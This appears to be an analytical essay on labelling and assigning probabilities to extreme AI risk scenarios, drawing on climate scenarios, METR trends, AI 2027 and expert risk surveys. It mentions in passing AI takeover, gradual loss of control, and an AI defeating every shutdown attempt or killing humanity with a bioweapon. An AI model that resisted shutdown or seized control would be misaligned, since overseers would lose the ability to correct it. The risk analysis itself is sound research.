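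Small differences in the strength of this feedback lead to very different futures. Suppose the horizon starts at 27 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If every later doubling also takes 3.6 months, the horizon will double ten times in three years, reaching about 14 working years. If each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last, the horizon will double about seven times, reaching about two working years. If each takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings will fit into the same three years. That is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the process first, but the calculation does not show where.

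The three paths are hard to tell apart at the start. After 14 months, the accelerating path is less than twice as high as the steady one, and the slowing path is even closer to it. METR's estimates often have an error that large. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a curve that eventually levels off. With data only from the early part of the curve, small differences can lead to "wildly different" ceilings.

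Direct evidence about the feedback is scarce, and companies control much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a study in which METR saw confidential material from Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that the study found a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to take much of the evidence about AI research on trust, unlike a rise in emissions, which anyone with the right instrument can check for by measuring the CO2 in the air.

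Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the usual tests measure what matters here, because most of them use tasks with checkable answers. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat the test with better models, which is sensible given how quickly the scores at Epoch rose. A feedback could also begin even if AI can't do all of a researcher's job, because faster programming and experiments would save time.

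### Shorter scenarios and quicker checks

RCP8.5 runs to 2100, but many AI scenarios cover only five or ten years. In a five-year scenario, the 20 months between March 2025 and November 2026 would be a third of the period.

The measurements also arrive sooner in AI. The CMIP6 climate projections took about five years, while METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. An AI risk analyst can therefore learn within a year that a scenario is wrong, while its author still remembers the reason for each assumption.

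But the tests become outdated just as quickly. As AI models began to solve most of METR's older tasks, the estimates became less precise, and METR had to add harder tasks. Climate modellers could reuse a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre to compare old and new climate models, but METR had to change its tasks to keep measuring the newest AI models.

The early years may also be the least informative, as they were for RCP8.5. In many AI scenarios, the most extreme events, such as AI taking over most of AI research, come near the end. A scenario can therefore match events for three years and fail in the fourth, or lag for a year and still be right about a danger but wrong about its date.

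### Extreme growth and extreme harm

An AI scenario can be extreme in its driver, such as very fast growth in capability, or in the response, meaning how much harm follows from a given level of capability.

In climate research, emissions are the driver and warming is part of the response. The MIT Climate Portal gives a warming range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C for a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre, and 2.1°C to 3.5°C for 4.5 watts. These ranges overlap slightly, even though one forcing is nearly twice the other. Because the same forcing can lead to different amounts of warming, ScenarioMIP could drop the emissions of SSP5-8.5 without ruling out 4°C of warming.

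AI with ordinary capabilities could also cause severe harm. If many hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on the same model, one fault or attack could disable them all at once. A criminal group might use a widely available model to attack a water system. Neither case requires AI to improve itself or outwit the people who run it.

The slow pace of organisations, which Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, may make some of these harms worse. A hospital may need years to approve a new AI tool or replace vulnerable software, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, without anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues draw a similar practical conclusion. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

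People could also lose control gradually, by handing decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that public alarm and political conflict would probably interrupt this process. But the paper does not rule out an attempted takeover by AI or other unlikely events with severe effects.

Most of the risk can remain after an extreme driver is ruled out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose very fast growth has a 10 percent chance of occurring and would lead to severe harm 30 percent of the time. Ordinary growth has a 90 percent chance and would lead to severe harm 5 percent of the time. The total chance of severe harm is 3 percent plus 4.5 percent, or 7.5 percent. If new evidence then rules out very fast growth, ordinary growth becomes certain and the chance of severe harm falls to 5 percent, which is two thirds of the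 original risk.

The result would be different with other numbers. Some harms, such as a system defeating every attempt to shut it down, may be possible only with very advanced AI, and slower growth would make them less likely or at least delay them. Climate researchers can use tested models to estimate the response to a lower forcing, but an AI risk analyst who rejects a scenario because its growth is too fast has to check whether each harm in it depends on that growth.

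## How should an extreme AI scenario be labelled?

Analysts have to tell readers whether a scenario is extreme in its growth or in its harm. AI 2027 was presented as an attempt to predict the future. Three public bodies and think tanks instead wrote sets of scenarios and declined to say how likely each one was. Many readers misunderstood AI 2027, and the other scenarios could be misunderstood in similar ways.

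### What AI 2027 was meant to be

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over programming at a fictional American company in early 2027. They then speed up its research so much that by about the end of the year they far surpass humans at every mental task. China steals one of the models and stays close behind. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down for a few months and people stay in control. In the other, it keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

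The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the story the team's "best guess" and adds, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It also says that the story is one of many possible futures and not a recommendation. RCP8.5's designers never claimed that their scenario was a best guess or that it aimed at predictive accuracy.

The team was more confident about some parts of the story than others. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan (2026) asked Lifland, one of the main authors, whether readers should take the story as plausible, as most likely or as the median outcome. Lifland answered that the team had tried to write what it thought most likely for the most important points, then added details that were each improbable. For example, the story needed to give the AI a particular goal, and Lifland recalled thinking that this goal had a chance of perhaps 10 or 20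 percent. He also put the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans at below 50 percent.

A story made up only of likely events would be misleading too. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who always writes the most likely next step will leave it out, even though it has a two in three chance of happening at least once over three years. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably contained too few such surprises.

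### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title of AI 2027 caused more confusion than the story's details. When the team published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

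The mode and the median differ when a forecaster thinks AGI could take much longer than expected but cannot arrive much sooner. Suppose she gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 15 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her most likely year, the mode, is 2027, but she sees only a 25 percent chance of AGI by the end of that year. Her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent.

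The team knew about this gap before publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's drafts, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI develops faster than in about 80 percent of the futures the team considered possible.

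That description was helpful, but it appeared in a blog post. Until November 2025, the website itself explained the difference between the mode and the median only in a footnote. The team then added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings".

Even the 80th percentile describes only how soon things happen. During 2027, the AI systems in the story go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. The team called this pace roughly its median guess, and thought the change could be up to five times slower or faster. No single percentile can describe AI 2027 as a whole, because it combines an early date with a median pace and a goal for the AI that Lifland thought fairly improbable.

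### How people read it

Some newspapers presented AI 2027 as a firm prediction. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a "detailed fictional scenario" in the text but a forecast in the headline. One headline for Douthat's New York Times interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

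In January 2026, after the team released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team objected that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027, and that others compared its old most likely year with a new median.

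That comparison exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 made the shift look like about three and a half. The team admitted that the mistake was easy to make because they had not displayed their old medians prominently.

Other readers took the story for a worst case. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a post on the New England Skeptical Society's blog, called it "a sci-fi worst-case scenario". On the Lawfare podcast, the host asked Kokotajlo about the worst case the team had described. He replied that it was the scenario that "seems most likely to us", but that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways.

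Someone who misreads the story as a firm prediction may plan for a single year and then dismiss the whole danger if nothing dramatic happens by 2028, while someone who misreads it as a worst case may feel free to ignore it from the start. The NESS made neither mistake. It called the scenario unlikely in its post, but also suggested adding 20 years to the dates and asked, "Does that make you feel much better?"

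Some people read AI 2027 as advice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. The critique *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that people broadly took it as a recommendation, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. The critique quotes an interview in which Vance was asked whether, given the arms race, the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered, "I don't know." One interview is weak evidence of how most readers took the story, but it shows that they included people with power over AI policy.

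Lifland told Filan that the name AI 2027 had led many people to focus on the date, more than the team had anticipated. He was glad they had realised AI might advance quickly, but said some fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that the year was not the team's median forecast.

He was also disappointed that few good alternative scenarios appeared, although the team had offered prizes for them. Similarly detailed scenarios set in 2030 or 2040 might have made it clearer that 2027 was one possibility among several. RCP8.5 had a similar problem because it was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy.

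### What the dates assumed about governments

AI 2027 includes many government actions. For example, China merges its AI research into one national effort, and American officials join a committee that oversees the leading company. But it was unclear what the team assumed about governments when forecasting dates.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting when AI would actually reach each milestone, or when it would do so if progress went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their later forecasts would assume the fastest technically feasible progress.

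A baseline that assumes no deliberate slowdown can differ a lot from a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows it down, and a 30 percent chance that governments or companies would delay it beyond 2030 in that case. The chance that AGI arrives by 2030 is then 35 percent. The 50 percent is a baseline for judging what a deliberate slowdown would achieve, and the 35 percent is a forecast of what will happen. The label "business as usual" blurred the distinction between baseline and forecast for RCP8.5.

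A forecast can be separated from its assumption even when the source states both. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Stating the condition in the same sentence as the forecast is good practice, but the post's full title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" without the condition.

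### Scenarios without likelihoods

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to AI 2027. It gives officials five scenarios to test their policies against, and says the scenarios "are not predictions" and that estimating their likelihood is outside its scope.

In two of the scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy it continues, and by 2030 AI matches most humans at most mental tasks. In the last, Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Companies and countries in this scenario race each other and neglect safety, and AI systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks.

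When the Office developed its method in 2023, it chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how much countries cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. That gave 32 combinations. The Office removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version uses the same method with six uncertainties. Because the experts voted for variety, Take-Off being one of five scenarios does not mean it has a 20 percent chance of happening.

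All five scenarios leave out action by the UK government but include action by others. In Augmented Growth, for example, international standards keep most AI systems secure. British officials can therefore add a policy to a scenario and see what difference it makes, as the town planner did with water meters. Without an added policy, no scenario describes what will probably happen in Britain, even if the rest of the world follows it exactly, because the British government will presumably act.

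The foreword also expresses the hope that departments will use the scenarios as a "shared baseline". The phrase seems to mean a common starting point for discussion, not a baseline in the climate researchers' sense, but an official could easily take it to mean the expected future.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* also uses "baseline" loosely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published these four scenarios in February 2026. They range from stalled to accelerated progress, and draw on expert opinion and the OECD's own indicators of AI capability. They also informed the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review of the risks of AI. A report that takes scenarios from another should restate their purpose and assumptions, since many readers will see only the second report.

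The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developed five AI scenarios with two endings each. It cites the climate researchers' SSPs as one of the examples it followed. It started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

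The Centre left out a future in which powerful AI models are freely available but there is no large-scale misuse. It explains that it excluded this future "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is sensible for a set of stress tests, but it means the share of endings with serious misuse is not an estimate of how likely misuse is.

The Centre considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it. Instead, each scenario begins with a list of assumptions. In Plateau, for example, developers run out of good training data and investors lose interest. Readers can check each assumption as events unfold.

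The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also claims that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even widespread use of today's AI would change work and culture. Here, business as usual means that life goes on much as before, which differs from both meanings in the dispute over RCP8.5. For example, life may change very quickly if present trends in AI continue. Because the phrase has three meanings, it is best left out of AI scenarios.

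### When the current trend is exponential

As a replacement for "business as usual", the label "current trends continue" is less precise than it sounds, because when growth is exponential, small differences in the assumed trend soon become large differences in the result.

METR's time horizon shows how large the difference between trends can be. Greenblatt estimated in August 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The table starts from METR's figure of 27 hours for that month and continues each trend for two years.

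| Trend that continues | Time horizon in November 2028 | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of hours added each month as since March 2025 | 58 hours | 1.5 weeks |
| Doubling every 210 days (historical rate) | 300 hours | 7.5 weeks |
| Doubling every 185 days (2024 rate) | 420 hours | 10 weeks |
| Doubling every 135 days (2025 rate) | 1,150 hours | 7 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 2,700 hours | 16 months |

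An analyst could call any of these a continuation of the current trend, but the last result is nine times the historical one and almost 50 times the first.

People who study the same data also disagree about the present rate. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In March 2025, Todd published figures for the end of 2026 that he described as a continuation of the trend, and they turned out to be too low (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

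This matters for the British scenarios, which the Government Office for Science sorts by whether progress slows, continues or takes off "based on current trends". The same document reports that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. If it kept doubling that fast until the end of 2030, it would reach nearly 3,000 working years. If it instead doubled about every seven months, the historical rate, it would reach about two.

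Neither figure is a sensible forecast, and METR could not measure a horizon of 3,000 years. But if the trend that the Office cites did continue, the result would be closer to Take-Off than to the two scenarios in which progress "continues". The Office largely avoids this problem because it also defines each path by what AI can do in 2030. Those definitions are much more useful than the word "continue", because people can check whether AI meets them without agreeing on a trend.

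### What "unlikely" means to readers

Even scenario writers who refuse to give probabilities tend to use words that imply them, and people understand such words very differently. The Centre for Future Generations assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, but calls futures without major disruption "unlikely". The Government Office for Science writes that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030.

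In 1951 American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the group, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the wording.

The IPCC tries to prevent this by defining its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a chance of more than 90 percent and "very unlikely" a chance of less than 10 percent. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood these terms as intended. In the study, 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and said what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were too close to 50 percent, so they took "very unlikely"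 to mean a higher probability than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words. A later study by Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries found the same pattern.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *Improbable outcomes*, Teigen, Juanchich and Riege (2013) note that people asked for a number usually translate "unlikely" as a 10 to 30 percent chance. But when the researchers showed participants a range of results, such as how long a set of laptop batteries had lasted, and asked them to name an "unlikely" result, they most often chose one that had never occurred.

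If a writer calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely", one reader may imagine a 30 percent chance and another may imagine something that never happens. The word "plausible", which scenario writers use, has the same problem, since a reader may well take it to mean "fairly likely".

### A label with five fields

A short label could prevent some of these misunderstandings. The label proposed here, which is not an existing standard, has five fields. Each covers something that readers of AI 2027 or RCP8.5 got wrong or could not tell.

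The label should say whether the scenario is a prediction, a stress test, a warning or a recommendation. If the events never happen, that counts against a prediction but not against a stress test.

The label should state the scenario's **policy assumptions**, including which governments act and which of their actions the author leaves out. "No new policy" is too vague, since the British scenarios leave out only British policy. If the author gives dates, the label should also state whether those dates allow for a deliberate slowdown.

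**Position in a stated distribution.** This entry should state where the scenario falls in a named person's range of expectations, with the quantity estimated and the date of the estimate. For example, it should read "Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI, as of April 2025" rather than just "most likely". The name matters because informed people disagree. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the AI Futures Project now puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65 percent, and argues that this is too high. An author who has not made an estimate can write "not estimated", which leaves open whether every scenario ought to have a probability.

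The label should specify whether the scenario is extreme in its driver (the growth of AI capability), its response (the harm) or both, so that readers can judge how strongly evidence of slower AI progress should count against it.

The label should include the date the scenario was written and the date it will next be checked against events. Without a review date, readers can't tell whether an old scenario still reflects its author's views.

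The table fills in the label for AI 2027 and for Take-Off.

| Field | AI 2027 | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To predict; not a recommendation | To test and develop policy; not a prediction |
| Policy assumptions | Governments act as the team expected; a short slowdown in one ending, none in the other. Whether the original dates allowed for a slowdown: unclear | No action by the UK government; countries race and neglect safety. Details of other countries' policies: unknown |
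| Position in a stated distribution | In April 2025, 2027 was the team's most likely year for AGI, but earlier than its medians. Probability of each ending: unknown | Unknown, because the Office made no estimate |
| What is extreme | Driver: fast growth, at about the 80th percentile. Response: near-extinction in one ending | Driver: the most capable AI of the five scenarios. Response: severe risks, but the amount of harm is unknown |
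| Date and next review | April 2025, with a note added in November 2025. Next review: unknown | June 2026. Next review: unknown |

The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared AI 2027 with events. But a new forecast does not show whether the team still stands by the rest of the story. For Take-Off, the most important gap is the missing position. Without it, an official can use the scenario to find weaknesses in a plan, but cannot tell how much to spend on fixing them.

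### Would anyone read the label?

There is good reason to doubt that a label will prevent an extreme scenario from being misread. The AI Futures Project's forecasting website originally displayed results based on Lifland's estimates, with an explanation saying so. Several newspapers attributed the results to Kokotajlo anyway, as the Project complained in January 2026. The introduction to AI 2027 said that the story was not a recommendation, but *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that people took it as one. People also presented RCP8.5 as the expected future, despite a title that described its emissions as high.

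A vivid story also draws attention away from its label. Readers may remember the biological weapon long after they have forgotten the difference between a mode and a median. Lifland told Filan that a scenario makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does, and that it is more compelling to read to the end.

But where an author puts the information affects how well readers understand it. The volunteers in the 2009 experiment understood the IPCC better when the numbers were right beside the words. The AI Futures Project drew a similar lesson from the newspapers' mistake and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results by default, so that readers who skipped the explanation would no longer attribute the wrong forecast to him.

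The most important part of the label therefore belongs in the parts people quote, such as the title, the first paragraph and the caption of every graph. With a title such as "AI 2027: A Fast Scenario", even people who saw only the headline would have known that the team expected a later date. A name is not enough on its own, as ScenarioMIP's warning about its Medium scenario shows.

A label can be useful even if most people ignore it, because it gives others something to check a claim against. The AI Futures Project could correct the newspapers in January 2026 because it had a record of its earlier medians. Correcting people who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" was harder, because its developers had used the phrase themselves. A label would also put the relevant facts in one place for an official who passes a scenario on to a minister, or a journalist who wants to report it accurately.

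Before asking anyone to adopt the label, researchers could test whether it stops readers from taking an extreme AI scenario as a forecast. They could give 400 people the same summary of a scenario, half of them with the label, and ask whether they think the author expects it to happen. This would measure the difference between the groups to within about 10 percentage points. Researchers should also ask whether the scenario is worth preparing for, because a label that works might also lead readers to dismiss the scenario.

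## Should an extreme AI scenario carry a probability?

Labeling a scenario as having no estimated probability doesn't settle whether someone should have tried to estimate one. Climate researchers have argued about this since 2001, and people who forecast AI catastrophes now face most of the same difficulties.

### The argument of 2001

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 scenarios in 2000 without assigning a probability to any of them. The IPCC considered it impossible, even in principle, to quantify the uncertainty from factors the modellers had left out because they did not know about them.

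Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* the following year. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the argument that if experts do not assign probabilities, decision-makers will do so themselves, without the established techniques for controlling bias. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, disagreed in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

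Their case depends on the difference between a physical quantity and a social choice. More measurements can help scientists narrow down how strongly the climate responds to CO2, but future emissions depend on decisions that people have not made yet and that a published forecast can change. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) described climate change as a case of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. They warned that decision-makers tend to treat any probability distribution as a true picture of the future.

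Schneider was right that users would assign their own probabilities. In 2001, climate modellers who wanted a range of future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, which favoured whichever futures several teams happened to model. But the danger that worried Grübler and Nakicenovic remains when experts supply the probabilities, because an expert's probability for a social choice may also be a guess, and readers are more likely to trust it.

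### Why ScenarioMIP still gives no probabilities

Van Vuuren and colleagues cite three recent attempts to estimate the probability of future emissions. Liu and Raftery (2021) extrapolated from past trends in countries' populations, incomes and emissions per dollar of output. Moore and colleagues (2022) simulated how public opinion, politics and technology might influence one another. Rennert and colleagues (2022) combined statistical projections with expert judgements.

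Each method must make assumptions about the social choices in dispute. Extrapolation works only if the future resembles the past, a simulation of politics needs a figure for how strongly voters react, and a survey depends on who answers it. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider such studies valuable, but say the studies require choices and judgements that many researchers do not share. They gave no probabilities for ScenarioMIP's scenarios and left the question to other researchers.

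This caution is understandable, since estimates of RCP8.5's likelihood had ranged from virtually zero to 35 percent. But ScenarioMIP's designers still made rough judgements of likelihood, without putting numbers on them, because each scenario had to be plausible. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review by the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that anyone who includes a scenario must think it likely enough to be worth the time to study.

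### Why a detailed story has almost no probability

Some of the disagreement comes from asking for the probability of the wrong thing, a detailed story taken as a whole. Suppose an AI catastrophe story has five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the whole story is unlikely even though each step is likely. If the author adds ten more independent details that are just as likely, the chance falls below 4 percent.

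A complete story has far more than 15 details. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, any one richly detailed scenario has, in a purely mathematical sense, a "vanishingly small probability". Added detail may still make a scenario seem more likely to readers, because it makes the story easier to imagine.

The review also explains that a detailed scenario can have a meaningful probability if its details stand for a range of similar possibilities, so that a growth rate of 3.1 percent means "high growth" and not exactly 3.1 percent. Similarly, an AI story in which a virus shuts down the power grid in March 2029 could stand for any attack that causes a long blackout around that time. But the story's author then has to say how far events could differ from the story and still count as a match.

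An exceedance probability covers every route to a given level of harm. For example, a forecaster can estimate the chance that AI causes at least a million deaths by 2035, whether through an engineered disease, an attack on water supplies, a failure of military software or some other route. If there were 20 such routes, each with a 0.5 percent chance, and only one of them could happen, the total would be 10 percent. Someone who judged the routes one at a time could dismiss them all and miss a serious risk.

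Choosing one unlikely scenario out of many can also mislead users. *Global-Change Scenarios* gives the example of a coastal study that includes a sea-level rise of five metres from the loss of a major ice sheet. Users may overrate that outcome because it is vivid, or because they take its inclusion as a sign that the developers thought it likely. They may also pay less attention to other unlikely disasters that have no scenario. An exceedance probability does not single out one disaster.

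### What each error costs

An unlikely scenario can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose an extreme scenario has a 2 percent chance of happening and would cause 100 units of harm, and otherwise the harm is 1 unit. The expected harm is 2.98 units (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1), and the extreme scenario contributes 2 of them. A planner who treats the extreme scenario as the baseline will use 100, about 34 times the expected harm, while one who drops it because it is unlikely will use 1, about a third of the expected harm.

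Which error is worse depends on the probability, and for AI that is seldom known to within a factor of ten.

| Probability of the extreme case | Expected harm | Error from treating it as the baseline | Error from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 91 times too high | 9% too low |
| 2% | 2.98 | 34 times too high | 66% too low |
| 10% | 10.9 | 9 times too high | 91% too low |

Dropping the extreme case omits little of the expected harm if the case has a probability of 0.1 percent, but nearly all of it if the probability is 10 percent. An analyst who believes only that the probability lies somewhere between those values should therefore report expected harm as a range, from 1.1 to 10.9. Reporting 2.98 alone would suggest more precision than the analyst has.

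Expected harm is also only one way to compare risks. Many people would pay more to avoid a 1 percent chance of a large loss than to avoid a certain loss one-hundredth the size, especially if they could not recover from the large loss.

### When the rarest outcomes matter most

In the table, the worst possible harm is 100. The economist Martin Weitzman asked in 2009 what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst case could be.

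The answer depends on how quickly large harms become rare. Suppose that harm is always at least 1 and that the chance of reaching a given level falls a hundredfold each time the level grows tenfold, so that it is 1 percent for a harm of at least 10. The expected harm is then 2, and harms above 10 contribute only a tenth of it. If the chance instead falls only tenfold each time, it is 10 percent for a harm of at least 10, 1 percent for 100 and 0.1 percent for 1,000. Each tenfold range of harm, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, then adds the same amount to the expected harm, so the total is infinite if harm has no limit. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values become rare this slowly.

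Weitzman argued that climate damage could behave in this way. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to CO2, so their estimates have a heavy tail of very high warming. He combined this with the common economic assumption that a given loss hurts more the poorer people are, and set no upper limit on how much it could hurt. The expected harm then becomes infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything to reduce the risk even slightly.

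The main objection, which William Nordhaus developed in detail, is that the infinite result comes from assumptions about the far end of the tail. People cannot lose more than everything they have, so the harm has a maximum. In the heavy-tailed example, capping the harm at 1,000 gives an expected harm of about 8, and capping it at a million gives about 15. Without a maximum, the same argument would require almost unlimited spending on asteroids and every other remote threat to humanity, and nobody can spend everything on several threats at once.

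Weitzman accepted that real losses are limited, but stressed that the result depends on where an analyst sets the limit. His argument is a good reason to keep an extreme AI scenario in an analysis when nobody knows how quickly larger harms become less likely. But it is not evidence that AI risks have a heavy tail, and an analyst still has to estimate the scenario's probability, because a one-in-a-billion risk matters far less than a one-in-a-hundred risk under any finite limit on losses.

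### How forecasters estimate the risk from AI

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the risk by counting past cases. Nearly all the available probabilities come from asking people for their estimates.

The largest regular effort is a monthly survey introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It was set up with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, and also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers these groups gave in May and June 2026 to questions about catastrophe.

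The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 that rewarded its 169 experts and superforecasters for persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, and that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The institute's later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger worked together to find out why.

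*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

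| Who answered | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, 2026: median expert, superforecaster and member of the public | AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% |
| Panel, 2026: median expert | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030, 10% if it is rapid |
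| Tournament, 2022: median of 88 superforecasters and of 30 AI experts | The same, with no condition on progress | 2.1% and 12% |
| Collaboration: sceptical and concerned groups | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Delphi study, 2025: mean of experts | Catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | 21.5% without new safeguards, about 12% with practical ones |

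Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports estimates of 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these estimates are for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10 to 20 percent but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

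Differences between the questions also explain part of the spread in the surveys. The experts on the panel gave a one in four chance that a major AI harm, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by 62 percent gives roughly 15 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21.5 percent, even though their question covered a single kind of risk, with a similar deadline and a much higher threshold for deaths. But both studies counted financial losses of $100 billion, and Saeri and colleagues also counted damage that can't be measured in money or lives. They acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one of these harms and ignored the rest. An expert thinking of a costly cyberattack could reasonably give 21.5 percent, but a reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" may assume the figure refers to a million deaths.

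The panel's answers also have a heavy tail. The median expert's probability of a catastrophe that kills ten percent of humanity by 2050 is 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. These probabilities are only about 12 to 60 times lower than the 62 percent for the panel's other question, which concerned 50 deaths, but the death toll of more than 800 million is roughly 16 million times higher. A 1 percent chance of 800 million deaths means 8 million expected deaths. If these forecasts are roughly right, almost all the expected deaths come from the largest disasters, for which forecasters have the least evidence.

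### Do forecasters have a good record?

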